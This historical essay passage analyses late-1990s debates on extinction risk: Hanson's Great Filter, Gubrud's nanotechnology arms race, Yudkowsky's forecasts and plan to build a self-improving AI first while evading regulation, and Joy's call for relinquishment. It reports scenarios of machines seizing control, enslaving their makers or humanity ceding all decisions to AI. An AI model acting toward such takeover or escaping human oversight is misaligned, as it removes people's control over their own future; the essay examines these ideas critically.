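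At least one of these steps must be far less probable than it looks. Hanson calls the whole obstacle the Great Filter and asks how much of it is still ahead.

Hanson had been discussing drafts of the Great Filter idea on the extropian list since August 1996. On 21 September, in *Re: The Great Filter*, he told another member that if the filter lies ahead, humanity has only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of starting a wave of colonisation. He called this "a truly terrifying prospect" for an extropian and referred readers to Leslie's book for a list of disasters to avoid. The figure is a worst case, because it assumes that nearly every star produces a civilisation like ours and that all of them then fail. If only one star in a billion produces one, a trillion civilisations have failed, and the silence implies odds closer to 1 in 10¹².

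Discovering life elsewhere would therefore probably be bad news. When Hanson was writing, scientists had just reported possible traces of ancient microbes from Mars. If life had started there independently, the early steps would be easy and more of the filter would have to come later, possibly in our future.

Hanson shows that life's early appearance on Earth doesn't prove the early steps were easy. Suppose you have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and they take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost always fail. In the rare hours when you open all five, the three hardest locks take on average about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, although the last is a hundred times harder than the first. Intelligent observers exist only on planets where every step succeeded in time, so they can't judge how difficult a hard step was from how quickly it happened in their own past.

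Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence. In one illustration he spreads it over eleven steps, each with odds of about 1 in 100, and the last is humanity "either succeeding or destroying itself soon". The 99% chance of doom this implies comes from dividing the filter equally among the steps, and Hanson says that the division need not be equal.

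### How surprising is an empty sky?

The most damaging reply was *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), which Drexler himself wrote with Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord. People who expected a crowded universe had usually multiplied single best guesses for each step towards intelligent life, although nobody knows, to within many powers of ten, how likely some of the steps are. Suppose there is an even chance that life starts on one planet in a thousand or on one in 10³⁰. The average is about one in two thousand, which across a billion trillion planets suggests abundant life. Yet there is still close to an even chance that the Earth is alone. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord conclude that there was a substantial chance of an empty universe all along, and that pessimism about human survival based on the paradox is "unfounded".

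Someone might give a 50% probability to life being so rare that we are alone, 49.9% to life being common and often spreading between the stars, and 0.1% to life being common but almost always failing at our stage. Seeing no sign of aliens rules out the second possibility, which doubles the probability of a deadly future, but only to 0.2%. Someone who had instead given just 0.1% to life being rare, and the same 0.1% to life being common but failing at our stage, would now put the deadly future at 50%. Hanson's argument is therefore frightening only to people who were already confident that intelligent life arises easily, and nobody has good grounds for that confidence.

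If our existence is evidence for more observers, as Olum assumes, it strongly favours a universe in which civilisations are common but fail over one in which we are alone, because the first contains vastly more people at our stage. Anyone who uses this self-indication assumption to answer Leslie's argument therefore gives up the best defence against Hanson's. Brewer and colleagues avoid this problem, because under their rule our existence shows only that observers were likely to arise somewhere.

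Simulations by Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, also make radio silence less puzzling. Humans have been able to listen for only about 65 years, and in the simulations the median chance of receiving a signal in that time is below 42%, or below 6% if other habitable planets develop as slowly as the Earth did. But Hanson's evidence is the absence of visible colonisation, which doesn't depend on when humans started listening.

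### Survival under control or in stagnation

The Doomsday argument concerns only how many people will ever live, so a galaxy full of slaves would make us just as exceptionally early as a galaxy full of free people. A small captive population would not, because ten million people who each live for eighty years need only 125,000 births a year. A ruler could keep that many for more than a million years before the total reached 200 billion. A crowded, stagnant future on Earth would also make us exceptionally early, since at the present birth rate the total would pass 200 trillion in about a million and a half years. Even if the argument is sound, then, it fits a small, closely managed population as well as it fits extinction.

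Bostrom points out that the posthumans transhumanists hoped for might belong to a different reference class. If so, the argument shows only that humans will probably become posthuman before vastly more humans have been born. In *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct* (2010), Leslie himself concluded only that the chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high", which would also be true of a species that survived without colonising it.

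The Great Filter also doesn't distinguish extinction from staying on one planet forever, because both would leave the sky equally empty. When Hanson supposes a 1% chance of getting through the last step, he counts "permanently banning colonization" as a failure alongside self-destruction. He also thought people who prefer stability should worry if humanity might not live "long enough or free enough" for any of its descendants to reach the stars.

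Ordinary stagnation is a poor explanation of the silence, however. In a list message of August 1996, Hanson replied to the suggestion that advanced societies might lose themselves in virtual worlds. He pointed out that even these societies would want ever more hardware, and that a single dissenter might be enough to start an expansion. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), which proposes that civilisations slowly depopulate themselves, much like the unwillingness to rear children on Leslie's list, faces the same difficulty. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious group whose women have nine children on average. A few such groups would eventually refill a shrinking world. In Hanson's view, only a strong world government that regulated births, economic growth and even the spread of ideas could prevent this kind of selection, so stagnation would usually explain the silence only if it came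 with such control.

Physical limits are the main alternative. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that civilisations can't keep growing exponentially, so they could stagnate without any ruler holding them back. Whatever the cause, the halt would have to last to explain the silence. Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports Bostrom's point that the thousand years or so Europe took to recover from the fall of Rome are trivial for a civilisation that might last millions. Vinge's cycle of collapse and recovery would therefore explain the silence only if no civilisation ever escaped it.

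In his September message, Hanson replied to a list member who feared that ruthless AIs or a vicious grey goo might be the filter. Goo that consumed one planet and stopped would be consistent with an empty sky. But machines that killed or enslaved their makers and then spread out for more matter and energy would be as visible as any other colonists. Hanson's own picture of the first interstellar travellers includes machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram. If most civilisations ended that way, astronomers should see the results, so the empty sky is evidence against expansionist machines as the usual fate of intelligent life.

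## Yudkowsky on the race between nanotechnology and AI, 1999–2001

Eliezer Yudkowsky based his estimate of the danger of extinction on forecasts of nanotechnology and AI, whereas Leslie and Hanson tried to estimate it without forecasting any particular technology. At nineteen, he expected nanotechnology to arrive within about a decade and set off a war that would probably destroy humanity. He didn't think anyone could deter such a war or delay it for long, so he wanted to build a superhuman AI before it started. In March 1999 he told the extropian list that humanity had no more than a 30% chance of surviving.

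### Gubrud's arms race

Yudkowsky took much of his military reasoning from *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a Foresight Institute conference in 1997. Gubrud used two ideas from Cold War strategy: an arms race is unstable if a country gains a real advantage by surging ahead of its rival, and a crisis is unstable if whoever attacks first is likely to do better. Once both superpowers had thousands of missiles, neither could win a meaningful victory by building more or by striking first.

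Gubrud thought self-copying factories would bring back both kinds of instability. He supposed that such a factory might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, a country that starts an hour late is four doublings behind and faces a rival with sixteen times as many weapons. The race slows only when materials or energy run short, perhaps within a day. A government that suspects its rival has started can't safely wait for proof, and one that expects to lose a fair race has a reason to start early and in secret.

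A surprise attack would also become more advantageous as the weapons multiplied. The two sides' devices would mingle in the oceans and in orbit. An attacker could order all of its devices to fire at the same instant, but the victim's alarm could travel no faster than light. As the sea grew more crowded, each device would be closer to its nearest enemy and have less time to respond. Missile submarines had stabilized the Cold War because they could hide and then retaliate, but they couldn't hide in water full of tiny sensors.

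The victim might get hardly any warning. Gubrud imagined sabotage devices as small as tiny insects entering a country in peacetime and quietly disabling its weapons. A government that found a few of them might have no later chance to act, but it would hesitate to start a nuclear war over them because states usually put up with spying.

Gubrud qualified these claims more than Yudkowsky did. He wrote that nobody was close to building assemblers, and he doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead. He thought nuclear arsenals of hundreds of thousands or even millions of warheads might restore a balance of terror, though perhaps an unstable one. He proposed that countries ban weapons in space, station inspectors on each other's territory and eventually form "a single global regime" for security. Yudkowsky accepted Gubrud's account of the danger but showed little interest in these remedies.

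They also disagreed about which technology should come first. Gubrud pointed out that a fully automated factory can in principle copy itself even without nanotechnology, so AI alone might start the same arms race. He thought the world would adapt better if assemblers came early, because if they arrived after human-level AI, AI engineers working without rest would take them from breakthrough to full deployment too quickly for anyone to control.

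Gubrud imagined an AI that replaces soldiers and engineers and serves whichever state owns it, while Yudkowsky imagined one that outgrows its makers and ends the contest by being more intelligent than every contestant. If the first powerful AIs take orders, Gubrud's sequence looks safer. Yudkowsky's is safer only if an AI soon acts on its own judgement and that judgement is good.

### The case for building AI first

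In January 1999, in a list thread called *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky called Gubrud's paper the only "halfway sane analysis" he had seen. He wrote that nanotechnology is far more destructive than nuclear weapons, takes less visible preparation, suits a first strike better and offers larger rewards to whoever uses it. The threat of retaliation would therefore not deter attacks, and nuclear powers that felt threatened might strike before their rivals' new weapons were ready. He dismissed Drexler's active shields as "a pipe dream". He thought they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but that military ones would always defeat them.

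In that thread he named grey goo and a nuclear war provoked by nanotechnology as the most likely causes of death. In August, in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, he wrote that he was worried about "deliberately developed weapons" rather than goo, on the principle that people always use technologies with military potential. That principle is too strong, because the nuclear powers built tens of thousands of warheads after 1945 and exploded none of them in war. Yudkowsky attributed this restraint to special features of nuclear weapons that nanoweapons would lack. He may be right, but that would mean that whether people use a weapon depends on more than its military potential.

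Yudkowsky rejected delay for much the same reason as Drexler. Slowing the work down, he wrote in late 1998, would only give the technology to Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build assemblers. In September 1999 he went further, saying that if Zyvex got nanotechnology, he would be "fully in favor of their immediately conquering the world", because otherwise a "bad guy" would sooner or later get to some powerful new weapon first. The list member he was answering replied that such "control freaks" were what scared him most about the future. Though a self-described libertarian, Yudkowsky was prepared to accept a controlled future, at least for a while, to avoid extinction.

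The probability comes from a post in the thread *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, which a pseudonymous list member called den Otter quoted in his reply of 25 March 1999. Without superhuman intelligence "real soon", Yudkowsky wrote, "we're dead meat". He then estimated that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less", and gave these dates:

| Event | Earliest | Most realistic |
|---|---|---|
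| War with nanotechnology | 2003 | before 2015 |
| Self-improving AI becomes superhuman | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human becomes superhuman through advanced nanotechnology | 2025 | 2040 |

Yudkowsky's most optimistic date for Elisson, the AI he planned to build himself, was 2006. In both sets of dates, the war comes before the AI, which is why he was in a hurry.

The 70% risk of extinction from nanotechnology that later writers often attribute to Yudkowsky comes from subtracting his 30% chance of "making it" from 100%. He didn't write the 70% figure himself, and it should at least be "70% or more", because he thought the true chance of success was probably lower. Attributing the risk to nanotechnology is a further inference, since "making it" is ambiguous. At about the same time, he called the way superhuman minds would treat people "a fifty-fifty coinflip", in a passage that Billy Brown, another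 regular on the list, quoted on 26 March. If "making it" meant surviving both the war and the AI, a 60% chance of reaching AI in time would be enough to produce the 30% (60% × 50%), leaving at most 40% for war. If it meant only reaching the Singularity, the risk before AI was at least 70%, and the chance that people would also be treated well was about 15%.

Yudkowsky's 30% probably referred only to reaching the Singularity. He went on to say that he couldn't be "picky about what kind of Singularity" he accepted, which makes sense if the 30% included bad ones. The usual reading is therefore reasonable, but it leaves out the second gamble, on how the AI would behave.

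Den Otter thought superintelligence was more dangerous than nanotechnology, the reverse of Yudkowsky's view. He compared nanotechnology to "monkeys with fancy toys" and superintelligence to God, and said he would rather have no Singularity than live at the mercy of posthuman gods. He wanted to escape to Mars and would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could become superhuman himself. In July he called Yudkowsky's plan "reckless to the point of being suicidal", and Yudkowsky replied that he himself had used almost exactly those words about trying to slow the Singularity.

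In March, Yudkowsky replied partly by arguing from the odds that even a selfish person should bet on AI. If only one human could ever become a superhuman "Power", den Otter's chance of being that human was at most one in a hundred, whereas AI Powers, if they turned out friendly, might upgrade everybody. This is a good reply to den Otter's hope of getting there first, but it doesn't address his preference for no Singularity at all. Yudkowsky dismissed that option by putting the chance of a world with neither Powers nor deadly nanotechnology "as close to zero as makes no difference", so his argument depended on his forecast of the war.

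### Brown's objections

Brown had already questioned that forecast in late 1998. Even a fairly specialised assembler, he wrote, would have more parts than a space shuttle, and human engineers would have to design all of them. He expected progress to come in small steps, with no group ever far ahead of the rest. This is a strong objection to the idea that one laboratory could suddenly acquire the power to destroy the Earth. It is a weaker objection to Gubrud's argument, which assumes that the rivals are roughly equal and that a few hours' head start decides the outcome. But Gubrud's argument also requires factories that copy themselves quickly, and Brown gave a reason to expect that those would arrive late.

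Brown also denied that nuclear war would end civilisation. He thought the arsenals of the time could at worst set industry back to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades. The death toll would be huge, but the survivors would still reach a Singularity. Yudkowsky didn't dispute the numbers, but he guessed that humanity wouldn't have a better chance the second time, because the means to make nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet. On that view, even a nuclear war that humanity survived would be a disaster, because it would put AI at a disadvantage in its race with nanotechnology.

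When Yudkowsky explained that he meant military use and not accidents, Brown partly agreed. He wrote on 6 January that everything depended on when people learned to automate engineering. If they managed it well before the first assembler was built, the first country to use nanotechnology as a weapon would have a lead of a few weeks. A country willing to act decisively could use those weeks to dominate the world, but Brown expected hesitation, a very short arms race and a war that only some of the winning side's soldiers and leaders would survive. If automated engineering and primitive nanotechnology arrived together, governments would have time to adjust and a good chance of avoiding war.

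Two days later Yudkowsky reversed the outcomes. He thought primitive nanotechnology would bring unstable competition and wars fought with "half-baked weapons". If very advanced nanotechnology arrived all at once, he thought, whoever had it could easily seize control of everything and even move people off the Earth if something went wrong. He expected nanotechnology to start out primitive.

This disagreement matters for the whole plan because a program that automates engineering is itself a kind of AI. By Brown's reasoning, an effort to build AI first could produce machines able to design weapons before there was a superintelligence to stop their use. Yudkowsky's plan required an AI to pass quickly from useful tool to independent guardian, which he expected it to do by repeatedly improving itself.

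Later in January they argued about whether anyone could build up such weapons in secret. Brown held that many jobs can't be done by clouds of microscopic machines and need large ones, which are hard to hide. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of blowing up a planet, but not of getting started. He argued that a speck of dust could carry a few machines to the surface of the ocean, where they would copy themselves, sink to the bottom, build a few bombs, and float up again for sunlight whenever they needed power. He didn't estimate how long this would take or say what raw materials the machines would use, which were the difficulties Brown had in mind.

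By March, Brown was giving humanity "a very good chance" even without early AI. He was also more optimistic than Yudkowsky about AI itself. He couldn't imagine a mind that had improved itself quickly caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. If improvement were slow, he thought, no single mind would dominate, and a society of enhanced minds would keep its members in check. Both men wanted to speed up AI research, though Brown's main reason was that people would go on dying until someone achieved practical immortality.

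### Failure and regulation in *The Plan to Singularity*

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky sent the list a message announcing a long document on how to win the race. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he proposed to write an AI framework that anyone could use and improve, let an industry grow up around it, and finally build a self-improving AI by 2010, preferably by 2005.

Yudkowsky's definition of success required only one superhuman mind powerful enough to avert disaster and carry things forward. He defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, and added that billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure. He didn't mention enslavement or stagnation. Read literally, his definition of success would include a superintelligence that enslaved everyone, provided it prevented catastrophe and carried things forward.

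The omission follows from an argument in an earlier essay of his, which Ben Garfinkel quotes at length in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky wrote that civilisation keeps changing until it either creates superintelligence or wipes itself out, and that only those two states are stable. On this view, stagnation can only delay one of the two outcomes. If each year has a 3% chance of superintelligence and a 7% chance of extinction, the chance that civilisation eventually reaches superintelligence is 3 ÷ (3 + 7), or 30%. A ban that halved both yearly chances would postpone the result but leave the 30% unchanged. A crash programme that doubled the yearly chance of superintelligence to 6% would raise the eventual chance to 46%.

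But halving only the yearly chance of extinction would also raise the total to 46%, so the case for haste depends on the claim that nobody can slow weapons down without slowing AI equally. The argument also assumes that superintelligence and extinction are the only stable states. A world government with total surveillance, like the states Drexler described, might prevent both for a very long time. If such a government could last, a controlled or stalled future would be a possible final outcome, and a plan that made it more likely would have a drawback that Yudkowsky didn't count.

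He came close to this question in an appendix on how to choose between actions. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while for a second action the chances are 20% and 45%. These figures illustrate the method and aren't a second forecast. They leave 20% and 35% for all other futures, which he didn't describe. If war is worth 0 and the Singularity is worth 1, the second action is better when, and only when, those other futures are worth more than a third. Someone who expects them to be stagnant but peaceful, and considers such a world half as good as the Singularity, should therefore choose the second action.

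The appendix also explains why Yudkowsky chose AI over other routes to superhuman intelligence. He estimated when each technology would arrive if research continued at its current rate and none of the others intervened. He put nanotechnology at 2012, with a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after a series of breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He thought money and programmers might speed AI up by ten years, but that nobody could speed uploading up by thirty. If no one intervened, he expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world, though he found it hard to picture the steps. He wrote that most people would "likely" be casualties and that there was "a significant probability" that everyone would die, which was more careful wording than in the 1999 post.

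Yudkowsky treated regulation mainly as something to defeat or avoid. He thought supporters should be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the rules if those attempts succeeded. The project should keep copies of its work in several countries and move to Australia or China if necessary. Under a complete ban, it might have to go underground, with anonymous programmers sending in encrypted code. He hoped for "no interference from politicians", and thought that if the project could reach the Singularity without ever becoming a public issue, perhaps it should.

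Yudkowsky didn't want to rule the project himself. He wrote that power was something other people used to screw up your life, and he designed the Singularity Institute so that its engineers could leave with the code if the board interfered. The engineers would decide the AI's goals, rather than a government or a worldwide vote. This protects the engineers from interference, but it is a weak safeguard against a small group setting the terms for everyone else, because it gives no one else protection from the engineers.

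In section 3.5.3 he considered what to do if nanotechnology came first. The priority would be for some fraction of humanity to survive, probably on a space station that could support life indefinitely and was out of the line of fire before the weapons existed. In 1999 he had rejected den Otter's Mars colony as impractical, and Gubrud had warned that people who tried to seize territory in space might become the first targets. Yudkowsky also wanted an AI designed in advance to run on the very powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. It would make up for its lack of intelligence with enormous searches, as Deep Blue did when it beat Garry Kasparov at chess. If that failed, surgeons might attach tiny devices to a person's neurons to create someone clever enough to save the situation, but he noted that weapons would probably arrive before medical machines good enough for this.

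By now Yudkowsky agreed with Brown that a nuclear war probably wouldn't wipe out humanity. It would set civilisation back ten or fifty years, after which the survivors would face the same race. He suggested leaving them records of AI research, including a time capsule that could survive a thousand-year dark age.

In March 2000 Yudkowsky told list members who hoped to prevent a nanotechnological war that their task was "hopeless" in the long run. He said they should try to delay the war for a couple of years after the first nanocomputers appeared and get those computers to him, Moravec and two other researchers. He asked for at least 10¹⁷ operations a second, the higher of the two common estimates for a human brain, and preferably 10²¹. If governments insisted on regulating the machines, he wanted enough influence to obtain "four or five licenses".

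### AI becomes the main danger

In January 2001, in a reply to a list member who feared AI more than nanotechnology, Yudkowsky described the odds in a new way:

P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first builders get it right)

"Friendly" was his term for an AI that reliably benefits people. The formula counts no chance of survival if nanotechnology comes first, which is more pessimistic than his own fallback plans. It also makes the nature of the AI as important as how soon it arrives. If each factor is 67%, the product is 30%, and guaranteeing that AI came first would raise it only to about 45%. Yudkowsky still called AI "much less risky than nanotechnology", because he believed he knew how to make it Friendly, whereas every path he could imagine for nanotechnology ended in a short war. He added that a Friendly AI would help people handle nanotechnology,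 while nanotechnology would only make it easier for careless people to build an AI by brute force. Bostrom made a similar point a year later.

*Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky published through the Singularity Institute in June 2001, was a book-length attempt to get the last factor right. He asked how to give an AI goals that would help people and that it would keep after rewriting itself. Because he now thought engineers had to design benevolence, even a project that won the race could fail, although he remained confident that his institute could solve the problem. The institute guessed that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

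By December 2004 he had lost this confidence, writing in a message that he had been mistaken earlier in his life about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. This is hard to reconcile with the even odds he gave in March 1999, so either his opinion had swung back and forth or he was simplifying it in hindsight. Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, but that in his published accounts of his errors he mostly explains why he took so long to fear AI and doesn't discuss the failed forecast about nanotechnology.

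Garfinkel considers that forecast relevant to Yudkowsky's later estimates because both express very high confidence that a new technology will soon kill everyone. Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would do so at around 50% in the early 2010s and was close to certain by 2022. Garfinkel admits that he picked his examples to show Yudkowsky at his worst. One reply to his essay argued that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who opens up a subject, and others compared the early forecast to a silly school essay. Garfinkel answered that few twenty-year-olds start an organisation and devote years of work to such a belief. He is right that it was more than a youthful aside. Still, a bad forecast about one technology is limited evidence about another, and the later arguments about AI have to be judged mostly on their own merits.

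Nanotechnology remained in Yudkowsky's warnings. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes his later scenario, in which a hostile AI invents nanomachines and uses them to kill everyone. He and Nate Soares use nanotechnology similarly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Having a superintelligence design the machines partly addresses Brown's expectation that human designers would be the bottleneck, but it wouldn't remove the limits on materials, energy and manufacturing. The book convinced Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, that governments should be more cautious about AI, but he still suspected "practical bottlenecks" when he read that such machines might consume the Earth's surface within hours or days.

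## Joy, Kurzweil and More on giving up dangerous technologies, 2000

Bill Joy had a far larger audience than Yudkowsky and his opponents, who argued on a mailing list that few outsiders read. Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology. In April 2000, *Wired* printed his long essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might drive humanity to extinction, and he wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. Karin (2000) reported that by July he had repeated the warning on CNN and at Aspen Institute forums. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that broad bans would make the danger worse. Max More of the Extropy Institute agreed with Kurzweil, in harsher terms.

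### Kaczynski's two futures

In the autumn of 1998 Joy met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference and heard him argue that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation, and he learned only when he turned the page that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", had written it. Kaczynski was a former Berkeley mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded 23 between 1978 and 1995, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*. He had threatened more killings to get his 35,000-word manifesto against industrial society published. Joy thought him criminally insane but saw "some merit" in the reasoning.

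Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. Then people either let the machines make all the decisions or keep control of the machines.

In the first case, people hand over one decision after another because the machines get better results, without deliberately giving up power or the machines seizing it. Eventually, running society becomes too complicated for any human to manage, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Humanity's fate would then depend on how the machines behaved, which Kaczynski thought nobody could guess.

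In Kaczynski's second case, a tiny elite controls the large systems, while everyone else controls at most a car or a personal computer. The elite has better techniques for managing the masses and no longer needs their work. If it is ruthless, it may exterminate them. If it is humane, it may use propaganda or biology to lower the birth rate until they die out. If it consists of "soft-hearted liberals", it will feed everyone, give everyone a wholesome hobby and send the dissatisfied for "treatment". Life would be so purposeless that the elite would have to engineer people to bear it. The engineered people might be happy, but they would have sunk to "the status of domestic animals".

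The second case starts where Drexler did, with rulers who no longer need workers, but adds control through kindness. The first case is harder to guard against because it has no tyrant and each step towards dependence looks sensible at the time. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That is little comfort here, since Kaczynski expects people to lose control gradually.

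In *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000), Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had spent months depressed about grey goo after reading Drexler, objected that Kaczynski offers a false choice. People who understood intelligence well enough to build it could also increase their own. They could also refuse to become dependent, as the Amish do. Enhancement helps only if nearly everyone gets it, because otherwise the enhanced become the elite. The Amish show that a community can avoid dependence, but they live under the protection of a state that uses the technology they decline. Toth-Fejel also attacked the idea that people without work are "superfluous", arguing that human worth doesn't depend on usefulness. He was right about worth, but that doesn't answer Kaczynski's prediction about how an elite would behave.

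Joy found a similar forecast in Hans Moravec's book *Robot*. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans couldn't afford to live. He compared this to the arrival of North American mammals in South America, where they wiped out nearly all the marsupials within a few thousand years. But he thought taxes on the robots could support people in style, "perhaps for a long while", so the outcome depends largely on whether humans still control the government.

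### Why a self-copying machine is worse than a bomb

Joy compared the weapons of the twentieth century with the technologies he expected in the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons usually required large programmes. Governments did most of this work in military laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit. Joy thought individuals would eventually be able to misuse these technologies with little more than knowledge. He also wrote that the products could multiply ("one bot can become many"), whereas a bomb explodes only once.

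Giving many people such power is dangerous even if almost all of them are harmless. Suppose each person able to cause a global disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. With ten such people, the chance that at least one of them tries in a given year is about 1 in 100,000. With a million, it is about 63%. Joy had in mind Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist driven mad by grief releases a plague. He remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had studied mathematics rather than molecular biology.

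Joy's phrase "knowledge alone" was an exaggeration. A plague-maker needs a laboratory, and someone with plans for a nanoweapon still needs an assembler. Joy was more careful about biological weapons, which he said take an enormous effort to create but are easy for others to copy afterwards. By that account, individuals become dangerous only after a large organisation has done the difficult initial work and the tools have spread.

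Joy's sense of urgency was recent. He had expected progress in computer chips to slow around 2010, and physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology wouldn't work soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed enough for an intelligent robot. He thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers was "quite likely" within twenty years.

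Joy had spent his career trying to make software reliable, with modest success by his own account. He argued that people who overestimate their ability to design an operating system will also overestimate their ability to design a successor species. He knew complex engineering well, and none of his critics had a good answer to this argument.

### The odds Joy cited and what they leave out

Joy cited two estimates of the danger, one from Leslie and one from Kurzweil. He gave Leslie's 30% risk of extinction without mentioning that it covered the next five centuries, which makes it sound more immediate. He quoted Kurzweil as believing in "a better than even chance of making it through", with the caveat that people had always accused Kurzweil of optimism. Kurzweil's estimate also has no time frame, and it is consistent with any chance of failure below 50%.

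Joy added that these estimates "do not include the probability of many horrid outcomes that lie short of extinction". He was right about Leslie, who estimated only whether humans would survive. Such an estimate would omit much of what Kaczynski's passage describes. Humanity would survive even if an elite of ten thousand killed six billion people, or if everyone lived like a domestic animal. Of the outcomes in the passage, only rule by machines could end in complete extinction, and Kaczynski doesn't say that it would.

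To include the other bad futures, one has to estimate how likely they are if humanity survives:

P(bad future) = P(extinction) + P(survival) × P(horrid outcome, given survival)

If we take Leslie's 30% risk of extinction and assume, purely for illustration, that survivors have a one-in-four chance of a horrid future, the total risk of either outcome is 30% + 70% × 25%, or 47.5%. Leaving out horrid futures could therefore matter a good deal, but Joy didn't estimate how much.

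Kurzweil's figure is harder to correct because the words Joy quotes don't show whether "making it through" meant only surviving or surviving in good shape. If it meant only surviving, Joy's remark applies, and a 55% chance of survival would leave about a 41% chance of a tolerable future on the same assumption. But few people would say that a species living as pets had made it through. If Kurzweil meant surviving in good shape, his figure already counted such outcomes as failures, and deducting them would count them twice.

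Joy's remedy, a ban on research, could lower the risk of extinction but make lasting surveillance or stagnation more likely, and he wanted to count those outcomes too.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy considered two other options. He thought colonising space would leave most people behind, and that the colonists would probably take their problems with them. Drexler's active shield might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect, and Joy thought shields against engineered diseases or robots would be no safer. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

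Joy's cautionary example was the Manhattan Project. Its scientists set out to build a bomb before Hitler did but carried on after Germany's defeat, which Joy attributed mainly to momentum. They also went ahead with the first test after a calculation gave a three-in-a-million chance of setting fire to the atmosphere, though Edward Teller later said he had been able to rule that out. In 2000, by contrast, no implacable enemy was forcing anyone to hurry. Joy feared an arms race as much as Yudkowsky did, but he thought it hadn't started and people could still decide not to start it.

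Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The government had realised that it would be paying to invent weapons that terrorists and hostile states could then copy. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The same reasoning supports stopping other research early, while that research still takes a large and visible effort.

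The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The United States hardly needed the weapons it gave up, because it kept its nuclear arsenal, whereas companies expected fortunes from genetics and robotics. Joy admitted that commercial and military uses of the new technologies would be hard to separate. He thought inspectors would have to check private companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would have to take an oath and report colleagues who broke it. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

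Joy never listed the research he wanted to stop. He called for a wide public discussion, perhaps connected with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists had discussed nuclear weapons since 1957. His critics mostly attacked a ban on whole fields of research, which his wording suggested but he didn't spell out.

### Kurzweil and More reply

Kurzweil agreed with most of Joy's account of the dangers. In *Promise + Peril* (*Interactive Week*, October 2000), he wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. He expected self-copying nanomachines to take more than ten years to arrive, and probably more than twenty. He wrote that he and Joy disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad a ban should be.

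Kurzweil thought that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a field, because it wasn't a single project. Thousands of engineers were making things smaller for unrelated reasons, and they would eventually reach the scale of molecules. In support he quoted Kaczynski, who had argued that society can't discard the "bad" parts of technology and keep the good ones, because modern medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing. Kaczynski concluded that society should get rid of all of it. Taken literally, his argument also rules out the narrow limits that Kurzweil favoured. Kurzweil needs a weaker version, in which whole fields are inseparable but engineers can still leave out particular dangerous designs.

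Kurzweil argued that a broad ban on dangerous technologies would lead to deaths. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that governments were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the same techniques. He also thought the ban would fail, because it would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with "a monopoly on deadly expertise".

That last argument depends on how much of the work people can do in secret. A few fugitives could hardly have built the computer industry, and a ban that cut off investment and skilled staff might delay a technology for decades. But if individuals or small groups can do the work by themselves, as Joy feared, a ban on open research mainly stops the people who might have built defences. This is one of the strongest arguments against his remedy, at least once the basic discoveries exist.

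The law professor Glenn Reynolds, whom *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, linked Britain's 1875 ban on private experiments with explosives and rockets to the fact that German missiles fell on London in the Second World War, rather than British ones on Germany. A single case, with nearly seventy years between the ban and its supposed effect, proves little. Germany's own history suggests that restricting one weapon can encourage the development of another. The Treaty of Versailles restricted the country's heavy artillery but didn't mention rockets, which gave the army a reason to develop them.

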